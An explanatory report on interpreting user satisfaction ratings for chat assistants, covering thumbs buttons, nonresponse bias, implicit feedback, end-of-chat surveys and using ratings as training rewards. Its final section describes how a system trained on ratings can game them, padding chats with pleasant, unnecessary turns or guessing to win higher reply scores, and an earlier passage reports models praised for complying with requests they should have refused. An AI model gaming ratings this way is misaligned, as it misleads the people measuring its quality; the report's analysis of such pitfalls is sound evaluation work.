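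Any score needs to be compared with a trivial baseline. The obvious one for accuracy is to guess the most common rating every time, and for an F-score on dissatisfying replies it is to flag every reply. If 16% of the replies are dissatisfying, flagging them all gives a precision of 0.16, a recall of 1 and an F-score of 0.28. At that share, only the learned rubric and the memory judge in the test by Wang and colleagues would beat the baseline. For correlations, a useful baseline is each user's average rating from earlier conversations, which shows how much of the result comes from knowing which users rate generously.

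Schmitt and colleagues averaged recall over all the ratings, which keeps the most common ratings from dominating the score. But this measure treats predicting a 1 for a dialogue rated 5 as no worse than predicting a 4. Also reporting the average error or a weighted kappa makes up for this.

Finally, a predictor needs separate results for turns and for dialogues, because success at one level does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a model could give every reply in a chat that chat's correct average score, which would be 3 for all five replies to the traveller. Its dialogue scores would match the users' averages perfectly. Its turn scores would also correlate with the real ones across the whole collection, since replies in good chats tend to be better than replies in bad chats. But an engineer could not use those scores to find which replies offered the traveller the wrong trains.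 Calculating the turn correlation within each dialogue, and then averaging over dialogues, would reveal the problem.

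## Interpreting thumbs ratings on an assistant's replies

Many assistants built on language models show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. A thumb is a binary rating of one reply by the user who received it. Users choose whether and when to give one, unlike the turn raters in the studies above, who scored every reply the researchers assigned to them.

If the railway's assistant had these buttons, the traveller who rated its replies 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 might click thumbs-down under the trains on the wrong date and thumbs-up under the confirmed booking. She might leave the clarifying question unrated because neither button fits, and the list of the right trains unrated because, although she liked it, she was too busy reading it. The log would show the same blank for both.

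### A verdict on the reply or on the chat

A thumbs button under a reply appears to rate that reply alone, but a user who wants to rate the whole chat may have no other button and use the one under the last reply. The traveller's thumbs-up under the confirmation could mean that the train was right or that she was glad to have finally sorted it out. A thumbs-down there could be a complaint about the two corrections she had to make.

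Researchers differ in how much of a conversation they link to a thumbs rating. Microsoft tested SPUR, the method that derives a satisfaction rubric from rated conversations, on Copilot conversations in which users had clicked a thumb, and treated the click as a label for the whole conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using Anthropic's Claude may disempower people, analysed all the turns before the rated message. Neither choice shows whether users meant to rate one reply or the whole conversation. The laboratory study of web search described earlier found that satisfaction with one query depended partly on the other queries in the session, so earlier replies may influence a rating even when the user means to judge only one.

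A company could find out whether thumbs ratings of its own assistant refer to the reply or the chat so far by asking a random sample of users just after they click. It could also compare ratings of equally good final replies in smooth and troubled chats. If the replies in troubled chats get more thumbs down, users are rating more than the reply.

### How the buttons affect the ratings

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had rated a regenerated reply as better, worse or the same, and 29% had written a comment. Among the 78 who explained why they had used none of these features, the most common reason, given by 35%, was not knowing about them. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, though the association was weak. The sample does not represent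 ChatGPT's users in general, because respondents came partly from forums for AI enthusiasts and partly from a paid panel screened with questions about chatbot use and feedback.

About 53% of the people who gave thumbs ratings said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Company logs show far lower rates. Faulty memory is one possible reason, but someone who rates one reply in every ten-reply chat could also truthfully answer "every time" while leaving 90% of the replies unrated.

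The two buttons may also take different amounts of effort. In Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a set of guidelines for interface designers, a thumbs-down opens a form that asks for more detail, while a thumbs-up only changes the icon. Users can dismiss the form, but some may stop clicking thumbs-down to avoid it, and others may click because they want to explain what went wrong. In May 2023, ChatGPT opened a text box after either thumb, and by May 2024 it offered a list of complaints after a thumbs-down. A change like this can shift the ratings even if the replies stay the same.

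Cooper and Zafiroglu also report that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it. With the same design, a traveller who clicked thumbs-up under the confirmation and then found at the station that she had no booking could not withdraw her rating.

Other feedback buttons can be even harder to interpret than thumbs ratings. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a system that writes review comments on research papers. Users could like or dislike each comment and could also mark it as resolved. They marked 24% of the comments they liked as resolved, and 41% of those they disliked, probably because some people used the button to dismiss bad advice. A developer who assumed that users had followed the advice in every resolved comment would overestimate how useful the comments were.

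### Who clicks

Users rate few replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). The review system received 690 votes on 27,587 comments over thirteen weeks, a higher rate of 2.5%.

The 200 thumbs ratings in the Cider Chat data are also clustered. They came from only 120 conversations, whereas randomly distributed ratings would have come from almost 200. Some people evidently rate several replies in one sitting, so the 200 ratings represent fewer than 200 independent opinions.

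A low response rate would do little harm if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click. Suppose the railway's assistant gives 1,000 replies and 900 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the railway receives 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Its approval rate, the share of thumbs that are up, is 9/19 or 47%, although 90% of the replies were satisfying. This is nonresponse bias, and a formula gives its size:

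A = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Here A is the approval rate, s is the true share of satisfying replies, and k is how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is to click than a satisfied one. In the example, s is 0.9 and k is 10. The overall response rate does not appear in the formula, so collecting more clicks at the same rates will not bring A closer to s. With a million replies, the railway would have 19,000 thumbs and an approval rate of 47%.

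An analyst who knew k could work backwards to the true share:

s = kA / (kA + 1 − A)

The review system received 407 votes up and 283 down, an approval rate of 59%. The table shows what that could mean.

| If dissatisfied users are | Share of comments that satisfied |
|---|---|
| a third as likely to vote as satisfied ones | 32% |
| equally likely to vote | 59% |
| 3 times as likely to vote | 81% |
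| 10 times as likely to vote | 93% |

The usual margin of error for 690 votes is about 4 percentage points, but it covers only chance, not the much larger uncertainty about k. Without any assumption about k, the votes show only that users liked at least 1.5% of the comments and disliked at least 1.0%.

The bias could go in either direction. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people may be more likely to rate interactions that were notably helpful or problematic, so thumbs data may overrepresent both and underrepresent middling replies, such as the traveller's clarifying question. A company can estimate k by asking a random sample of users to rate a particular reply and comparing their answers with the unprompted thumbs of similar users. Some of the sample will decline, but there is far less room for bias when half of users respond than when only 1% do.

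### From replies to dialogues

Even if users rated every reply, the ratings would measure satisfaction with individual replies, not whole dialogues. Suppose each of a company's replies has a 0.95 chance of satisfying the user, independently of the others. The chance that all ten replies in a dialogue satisfy the user is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The company could therefore truthfully report that 95% of its replies satisfy users, even though about 40% of its ten-reply dialogues contain at least one unsatisfying reply.

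In real conversations, replies are not independent. The assistant that misunderstood the traveller's request went on to offer her trains on the wrong date, and a hard question can produce several bad answers in a row. The share of dialogues with a bad reply therefore depends on how the bad replies are distributed across dialogues. In every row of this table, each dialogue has ten replies and 5% of all replies are unsatisfying.

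| Where the unsatisfying replies fall | Dialogues with at least one |
|---|---|
| Some dialogues are bad throughout and the rest are perfect | 5% |
| One dialogue in ten is hard (32% bad replies) and the rest are easy (2%) | 26% |
| Independently of one another | 40% |
| Never two in the same dialogue | 50% |

When failures cluster, fewer users encounter one, but those who do have a much worse experience. The 40% figure, which assumes that failures are independent, is therefore probably too high for most assistants. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) studied 378 multi-turn coding conversations and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and the work shifted towards correcting errors. This is consistent with one failure making another more likely, but the cause could also run the other way, since users whose code doesn't work have a reason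 to keep writing.

If bad conversations are longer, they contribute more replies to the average. For example, if 90 short chats have two good replies each and 10 long chats have six good and six bad replies each, only 80% of the 300 replies are satisfying, but 90% of the chats contain no bad reply. Here the reply rate is lower than the dialogue rate rather than higher, so no fixed correction can convert one to the other. A bad reply also doesn't always leave the user dissatisfied with the conversation.

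### Feedback in the user's next message

Users often react to a reply in their next message by saying thank you, pointing out a mistake or asking the same question in different words. This implicit feedback needs no button and can cover many more replies than thumbs ratings do. It can also show what went wrong, as when a traveller writes that she asked for Thursday, not Tuesday.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 223 usable conversations and found 101 reactions in 77 of them:

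| Reaction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for something that was missing from the reply | 24 |
| Says the reply is wrong and how to correct it | 18 |
| Says only that the reply is wrong | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the assistant | 9 |

The researchers then had a language model search the full collection, and it extracted 173,859 reactions from 115,312 conversations, about 15 negative ones for every positive one. On the conversations the researcher had labelled by hand, only 43% of the passages the model picked out were correct, and it found only 58% of the real reactions. The researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable. In one, a user who had asked how the model worked then asked whether he could build it on his own computer. This could be a hint that the answer was incomplete, or it could be a new question.

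*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for user feedback in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found 8,186 satisfied messages and 27,711 dissatisfied ones, and the paper reports that 12.8% of conversations contained feedback. GPT-4 agreed with human experts fairly well on satisfaction (κ = 0.69) but less well on dissatisfaction (κ = 0.50).

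In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a very different figure for the same collection. They labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their sample is small, but a gap this large probably has more to do with what counts as feedback. They treat a request to label the y-axis of a chart as a sign that the chart fell short, whereas another analyst might see it as the natural next step. Automatic detection is also unreliable, since GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in their fully labelled conversations, even with their improved instructions.

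These counts cannot serve as satisfaction rates either, because users have more reason to complain than to praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanking the assistant has little practical use. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) instead examined users' own reactions to replies from 20 models and found that explicit approval was the most common reaction for every model (55% to 82%). It also found that users mostly extended the conversation whether their reaction was good or bad, so a follow-up request on its own is weak evidence of either.

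OpenAI's 2025 research on how people use ChatGPT found the opposite balance from the two public collections. An automatic classifier labelled the reaction in the user's next message as good, bad or unknown, and by July 2025 good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. Better models and different users could explain part of the difference. The classifier may also count fainter signs of approval, but OpenAI did not publish its instructions, so outsiders cannot check. The labels are also doubtful. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, an essay on the research, human annotators hardly agreed on how to label these reactions (κ = 0.13), and OpenAI validated its classifiers on only 149 conversations.

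Implicit feedback from a user's next message is also unavailable for the last reply in each dialogue. If the traveller closed the window after the confirmation, the log would contain her corrections but no evidence that the confirmation satisfied her. About two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have only one request and one reply, so they can't contain this kind of feedback. Combining the next message with thumbs ratings helps a little, since users can rate the last reply, but most will not.

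### What models learn from these reactions

Two of these studies report that training on implicit feedback improved language models, but other features of their experiments explain part of the gains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons with the originals. But the originals had been trained only to continue text, so training on ordinary chat might have improved them too.

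Shi and colleagues built 20,281 pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In the main version, the worse reply is the one the user complained about, and GPT-4 writes the better one from a summary of what the user seemed to want. The user never sees the new reply, so nobody knows whether it would have satisfied them. Training on these pairs raised the small model Phi 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training it on GPT-4's answers to unrelated requests, without user feedback, raised the score to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the data without user feedback led to a slightly higher score (40.6% against 39.4%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating GPT-4.

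Liu and colleagues separated these influences more carefully. They had GPT-4o-mini write three sets of new replies to WildChat requests and trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, on each set. They also tried rewarding the original replies that users had praised and penalising those that users had complained about. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench uses longer, harder requests from real users.

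| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies, rewarded or penalised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, with the complaint shown to GPT-4o-mini | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. A second model, Mistral-7B, scored 31.8 on WildBench with this method, compared with 56.2 with random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow such instructions less closely.

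Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users gave praise to encourage a model to carry out harmful tasks. A user can therefore be sincerely satisfied with a reply that a model should not learn from. The researchers concluded that implicit feedback is informative about users but noisy as a learning signal.

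### Using a thumbs rate

Thumbs are most useful for finding faults. A developer can find them by reading the replies with a thumbs-down, without knowing how many other users were unhappy. In the review system, for example, 71% of the disliked comments were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands for detail, and another 6% came from errors in reading the paper's text. These figures are enough to decide which of the reported faults to fix first. Thumbs won't reveal faults that users don't notice, such as a confirmation for a booking that doesn't exist.

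A company can also use the approval rate to compare two versions of an assistant, provided that it assigns users to them at random and keeps the buttons, the follow-up forms and the period the same. If dissatisfied users remain ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones, an improvement from 90% to 92% satisfying replies raises the approval rate from 47% to 53%. The rate moves in the right direction but exaggerates the improvement threefold. If a longer complaint form halves the number of thumbs down, the approval rate rises from 47% to 64% even though the replies are no better. Even with the same form, a new version could have a similar effect if, for instance, its friendlier tone made users reluctant to complain.

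Such comparisons need a lot of traffic. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the real improvement in this example, the railway would need about 1,050 thumbs for each version, which would take around 60,000 replies per version, and more if the same people clicked repeatedly. Reporting thumbs up and thumbs down per 1,000 replies alongside the approval rate helps show whether a change came from more praise, fewer complaints or fewer people clicking.

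The railway cannot work out from a thumbs rate alone what share of its dialogues left customers satisfied. It would also need to know how much more readily unhappy customers click, how much bad replies cluster in the same chats, and how customers weigh a bad reply against a good outcome. The buttons don't record any of this, so the railway has to ask some of its customers about the chat as a whole.

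## Interpreting end-of-chat ratings and surveys

An end-of-chat survey asks users to rate the whole dialogue. The result depends heavily on how the company words the question and which users are still there to answer it.

### What the question asks

Companies usually ask users how satisfied they were, whether the chat solved their problem, or whether they would come back. These invented answers show how the traveller, who got her ticket after two corrections, and the commuter, whose payment failed, might respond.

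| Question | Traveller | Commuter |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with this chat? (1 to 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Did the chat solve your problem? | Yes | No |
| How likely are you to use the assistant again? (1 to 5) | 2 | 4 |

The traveller is pleased to have her ticket but would rather phone next time than correct an assistant twice. The commuter's payment failed because his card had expired, and he doesn't blame the assistant, which was quick and clear. His chat would score higher than hers if the railway asked only about future use, but lower if it asked either of the other questions instead.

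Willingness to return also depends on the alternatives. If the railway's phone wait grew from five minutes to an hour, more customers would say they would use the assistant again, even if its replies stayed the same.

### The Alexa Prize

The best-documented end-of-chat ratings come from the Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon launched in 2016 for university teams building "socialbots", or chatbots for casual conversation. According to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), the goal was a socialbot that could hold a conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Alexa connected each user to a socialbot at random and anonymously (*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018), so teams could fairly compare ratings from the same period. Comparisons between months are riskier because the carefully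 timed email and social media promotions described in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) may have brought in different kinds of users.

Users could leave at any time, and Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" *Speech Sentiment* treats the answers as an approximation of customer satisfaction, but someone might enjoy five minutes of jokes and not want to hear more. The question was also somewhat hypothetical, since users could not choose their next socialbot.

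Amazon had planned to accept only whole-number ratings, but *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that many users preferred answers such as "three and a half", so the company added support for fractions.

*Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) analysed a month of conversations with the socialbot that won the 2017 competition. Users rated 43% of the 160,210 conversations that had three or more turns, with a mean rating of 3.65. About 40% of the ratings were 5s and 23% were 1s or 2s.

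With about 69,000 ratings, the margin of error is roughly 0.01 points, but nonresponse bias could be far larger. If the users who gave no rating would have averaged 3.0, the true mean is 3.3. Without any assumption about their ratings, the true mean could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.4.

Response rates can be much lower. In a later Amazon competition for assistants that help with cooking and home repairs, only about 10% of users gave a rating, according to *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features* (2023). The mean rating in its dataset works out at 3.4, which might suggest that users were mildly satisfied, but 58% of the ratings were either 1 or 5, so most people who responded were very dissatisfied or very satisfied.

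The Alexa Prize ratings also correlated only weakly with easily measured features of the conversations. Longer conversations with Sounding Board had higher average ratings, but the correlation between length and rating was only 0.14. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, found a correlation of 0.11 between length and rating for another finalist, Alana. The number of times users praised Alana also had a correlation of only 0.11 with their final rating, and some clearly bad dialogues received good ratings. Yet *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that no simple measure had correlated better with ratings than the number of turns.

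Measures of what happened within a conversation are more promising. Among conversations of 36 to 50 turns, Fang and colleagues compared those that users rated 5 with those rated 1 or 2. Users seemed engaged by 62.5% of the topics in the first group and 28.6% in the second. The number of engaging topics was almost the same (4.2 and 4.1), so a conversation may need few dull topics as well as several good ones. However, these figures rely on the socialbot's own estimates of engagement, some of which may be wrong.

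### Mood, personality and farewells

Some of the variation in ratings comes from the users themselves. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes an Alexa Prize socialbot that asked people at the start how they were doing. Those in a great mood later gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher, on average, than those who were unhappy. The bot's later replies could not have caused this initial mood, but the mood may have affected the conversation, because cheerful users might give fuller answers that are easier for a socialbot to respond to.

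With a gap this large, a change in customers' moods can shift a company's average rating even if its system stays the same. Users in a great mood were about seven times as common as unhappy ones. Suppose the railway's customers divide between these two groups in the same proportion, and a strike then doubles the unhappy share from one in eight to one in four. The average rating would fall by about 0.18 points (1.4 × 0.125). If the railway had released a new version of its assistant that week, its developers could easily blame the release for the drop.

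Personality has a smaller effect. Sounding Board asked some users questions from a personality test, and those who were more extraverted, agreeable or open to experience tended to rate it higher. After controlling for conversation length, the correlation was 0.20 for extraversion and 0.11 for openness. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues worked similar questions into a story told by an experimental assistant. More agreeable users gave higher ratings, while the effect of extraversion was not statistically significant. Together, the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings.

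Such traits bias the average if they also affect who answers. Of the 760 users in that study, 532 agreed to hear the story and 228 declined. Those who agreed were more likely to rate the conversation (44% against 32%) and gave it a higher average rating (3.63 against 3.0). The plain average of all the ratings is 3.48. Weighting each group's average by its total number of users lowers it to 3.44. The correction is small here, and it can only account for characteristics the company has recorded.

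How a conversation ends may also affect its rating. Larionov and colleagues noticed that users often had trouble ending a conversation, so they wrote a script that asked whether the user wanted to stop and then exchanged pleasantries. Conversations that ended this way were rated 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off as soon as it detected a wish to leave. The researchers attribute the difference to the pleasant ending, which would fit a recency effect. But they did not assign the endings at random, and people who said a blunt "stop" may already have been less happy than those whose vaguer remarks triggered the script. If the farewell did cause the difference, a company could raise its survey score without improving the rest of the conversation.

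### Deciding when a chat is over

A chat with an assistant often has no clear end, unlike a telephone call, which ends when someone hangs up. A traveller might close the window after booking a trip, return to the same thread the next morning to ask about taking a bicycle, and ask a week later about a refund for another trip.

Suppose a traveller makes three requests in one thread with a railway's chatbot. The railway could count the whole thread as one dialogue, start a new dialogue after 30 minutes of silence, or count each request separately. If the first two requests went well and the third failed, the railway would record one disappointing dialogue under the first method, but two good dialogues and a bad one under the third. The time limit can also split a single request in two. If the traveller took a 40-minute phone call halfway through changing her ticket, the railway would record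 an abandoned dialogue followed by an unusually easy one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, displays the survey question "How is Claude doing this session?" The post *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* describes it as sometimes popping up "mid-flow", before the session has ended. An answer given then is a cumulative rating of the session so far. It can't reflect what happens later, and a programmer who is happy after twenty minutes may spend the next two hours undoing the agent's changes.

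Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric" and says the prompt records only the rating. An earlier version of the page lists the responses as 1, 2, 3 or dismiss. After the rating, users may see a separate request to share the transcript, which they can refuse. Anthropic says it cannot use any of these responses to train its models.

Claude Code also keeps transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default so that people can resume a session. A rating given when a session seems to be over may therefore not be final. Users can change how often the survey appears or turn it off. If people who find it irritating turn it off, later results will not include their opinions.

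### Ratings of software agents

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* collected ratings during sessions rather than at the end. Users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, could give it one to five stars after each "work segment", which runs from the user's command until the agent stops. A segment resembles a turn, although the agent may take many actions within it. The researchers averaged the segment ratings to get a score for each session, so the score is not the user's overall judgment of the session. Users sent a median of 10 messages per session, but a session's score could come from a single rated segment.

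The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. About 5% of the sessions had a rating, and the mean rating was 4.07. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the agent to new conversations.

| Change to the agent | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +5.9% |
| GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.8% |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +3.1% |
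| Summarising earlier work sooner, to save money | No clear loss |

To get more from so few ratings, the researchers trained a model to predict satisfaction from features of the session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had pushed code to the project. They then adjusted the average rating for each version:

Estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

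λ sets the weight of the model's predictions. If ratings average 4.0, and the model predicts an average of 3.8 for rated sessions and 3.7 for unrated ones, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 4.0 + (3.7 − 3.8) = 3.9. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. It can't correct for dissatisfaction that affects who responds but doesn't show in the log.

The researchers report that this narrowed their margins of error by almost 40% on average. That seems too large, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings. In theory, a predictor with correlation r shrinks the margin to no less than √(1 − r²) of its original size, so the reduction here should be at most about 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen some of the ratings used in the comparisons, which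 would make the margins look smaller than they are. The advantage of Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor and the benefit of showing a plan were statistically significant only with the predictions, so both are less certain than the study suggests.

Rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones but otherwise differed little, so the people who rated the agent were probably more engaged than average. In rated sessions with GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and the agent pushed code 16% less often, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people were giving up. If those who gave up were also less likely to leave a rating, GPT-5's real disadvantage could be larger than 7.8%.

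### Users who leave before the survey

Suppose 1,000 customers start a chat with the railway. Of these, 300 leave early with a satisfaction of 2, and the other 700 reach the survey with a satisfaction of 4. If all 700 answer, the survey average is 4.0, but the true average is (300 × 2 + 700 × 4) / 1,000 = 3.4. The error equals the share of customers who left multiplied by the gap between the two groups:

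0.3 × (4 − 2) = 0.6

Everyone who saw the survey answered it, so the railway could report a 100% response rate and still be wrong by more than half a point.

Dropouts can even make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose that with a new version, 150 of the 300 early leavers stay until the end, and their satisfaction is 3 instead of 2. True average satisfaction rises from 3.4 to 3.55. But the survey now includes these 150 moderately satisfied users, so its average falls from 4.0 to 3.8, and a railway that relied on it would reject the better version.

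*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a study of using AI to conduct survey interviews, raises the same concern about its own satisfaction questions, which came at the end. It also treats the number of people who dropped out as a separate measure of the experience. It warns that people who reach the end may be tired and choose any acceptable answer, which is another reason to keep a survey short.

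The length of a survey can also change who finishes it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI assistants, 81% of those who finished were daily users, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who stopped. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 20 of those who stopped had rated ChatGPT, too few to rule out a real difference.

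Customers who leave early may also be satisfied, like one who only wanted the time of the next train. If all 300 had a satisfaction of 5, the true average would be 4.3 and the survey average would be too low. So the railway can't choose a correction without learning how at least some of these customers felt.

### What a complete survey misses

A single end-of-chat score does not show which reply was responsible for it, even if every customer answers the survey. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022) reports this problem with TacoBot, a cooking and home-repair assistant that a university team built for a competition. TacoBot's average rating rose from 2.50 to 3.55 during the competition, but because each dialogue had only one rating, the team found it hard to tell how much each component contributed to satisfaction.

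Comparing the averages of two versions also takes many ratings. Individual scores for Sounding Board typically differed from the mean by about 1.4 points. With the same spread, the railway would need about 3,100 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points. If only 10% of customers answered, it would need about 31,000 chats per version.

A survey at the end of a chat also misses later consequences. Suppose 100 customers rate their chats 5, but 8 of them find at the station that their tickets are invalid and would now give a 1. Their revised ratings would lower the average from 5 to about 4.7. Similarly, a programmer can rate an agent's work highly and discover a bug the following week. In the OpenHands data, satisfaction correlated at only 0.12 with whether the agent had pushed code to the project, and even pushed code may turn out to be faulty.

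### Running a better survey

The railway should choose which chats to survey at random when each chat begins. A common alternative is to make the choice after each question, as Kapa, a question-answering assistant for websites, does. According to the *User satisfaction* page of Kapa's documentation, each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey, after which that user won't see another for 30 days. Someone who asks one question therefore has a 4% chance of seeing the survey, while someone who asks ten has a 34% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰). This overrepresents long conversations, including those in which users have to keep rephrasing their question. If the railway instead selects one chat in 25 at the start, every chat has the same chance.

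The survey also needs a fixed trigger. For example, the railway could send it when the customer closes the chat window or after 30 minutes of silence, whichever comes first. Customers who have closed the window can't see a survey inside it, so they need an email or a notification in the railway's app. If some don't reply, the railway can offer a random sample of them a small reward to answer and use their replies to estimate how the others felt. It should keep the wording and trigger the same when it compares two versions of the assistant.

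To catch later consequences, the railway could randomly assign some of the selected customers to receive the survey after their journey and the rest to receive it immediately. Each customer should be surveyed only once, because people who answer twice may try to be consistent. The delayed survey should also ask whether the ticket worked. Otherwise a lower score could mean either that tickets had failed or that customers remembered the chat differently. Fewer people will probably answer the delayed survey, so the railway should also compare the response rates.

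Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a tool that lets administrators at companies with an Enterprise plan show employees short surveys inside Claude. These surveys could help with general follow-up questions, such as how useful the assistant has been over a month. They are less suited to tracing a problem to one conversation, because administrators see aggregated answers.

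Each survey answer needs a link to the log of its dialogue. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code can record when a session survey appears and how the user responds, along with a session identifier that other events in the session share. An organisation that collects these records can calculate the response rate, compare answered with unanswered surveys, and check whether low ratings tend to follow errors. It can do much of this without storing what users typed.

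The railway could likewise save the dialogue's identifier, the time of the survey and the number of the last reply before it. If the traveller then gave her chat a 2, an analyst could see the two corrections and any thumbs ratings she left. If low scores often follow wrong dates across hundreds of chats, the railway has a fault worth fixing.

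## Training a system on turn ratings or dialogue ratings

A rating can also serve as a reward, the number a system learns to increase. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot score millions of replies, so developers often collect some ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rest. The system then learns whatever raises the predicted rating, including habits its developers did not intend.

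### A guess or a question

Suppose the traveller writes that she needs to move her ticket to Thursday. The railway's assistant can guess that she wants to leave early and list the morning trains, or it can ask what time would suit her. If it lists the trains, she gives the reply a 4 because it looks complete, but then she notices that her discount ticket isn't valid on any of them and has to correct the assistant. If it asks, she gives the question only a 3 because she has to answer it, but the next reply lists the right trains.

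| | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first reply | 4 | 3 |
| Ratings of all replies | 4, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 5 |
| Sum of the ratings | 14 | 13 |
| Mean of the ratings | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Rating of the whole chat | 3 | 5 |

An assistant trained on the rating of its next reply learns to guess what the customer wants, while one trained on the rating of the whole chat learns to ask, unless guessing earns a higher dialogue rating too. That could happen if the guess is right nine times in ten, and chats earn a 5 after a right guess and a 3 after a wrong one. Guessing then averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, while asking might average only 4.7 because some customers find the question unnecessary.

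Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary training data encourages guessing because the people who compare replies usually see only the conversation so far. To them, a confident guess looks like a more complete answer than a clarifying question.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A simulated user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One model writes the code immediately and adds steps that nobody requested, such as converting everything to lower case. The user objects, and the final code is still wrong. Another model asks about the details first and ends up with code that passes every test. A language model judging only the helpfulness of the first reply rated the immediate code higher. Both first replies scored zero when checked for working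 code, because one was wrong and the other contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result, the question received a much higher reward than the immediate code.

### Longer chats and warmer endings

Adding up the turn ratings doesn't solve the problem, because on a scale from 1 to 5 even a terrible reply adds a point. In the traveller's case, the guess has the higher sum, 14 against 13, only because the correction led to an extra reply. Subtracting 3 from every rating helps because bad replies then lower the total, and the question has the higher total, 4 against 2. But an assistant could still raise its total by splitting one excellent answer (5 − 3 = 2) into three good ones (3 × (4 − 3) = 3).

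Using the mean of the turn ratings removes the reward for splitting a reply into more turns, but a system can still raise the mean by adding pleasant, unnecessary turns. The commuter whose payment failed gave five ratings that average 3.0. Two friendly closing messages, each rated 5, would raise the average to 3.6 even though he still had no season ticket.

A single rating of the whole chat avoids both problems, but it doesn't show which reply was responsible. The simplest training methods therefore make every reply in the chat more or less likely by the same amount, and the effect of each reply emerges only over many chats. Suppose a better reply raises the overall rating by half a point, and overall ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as they did for the socialbot Sounding Board. An 80% chance of detecting the difference then requires about 120 rated chats with each version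 of the reply. If only one customer in ten leaves a rating, that means about 1,200 chats with each version. If the same change raises the reply's own rating by a full point, and those ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, then 16 ratings of each version are enough.

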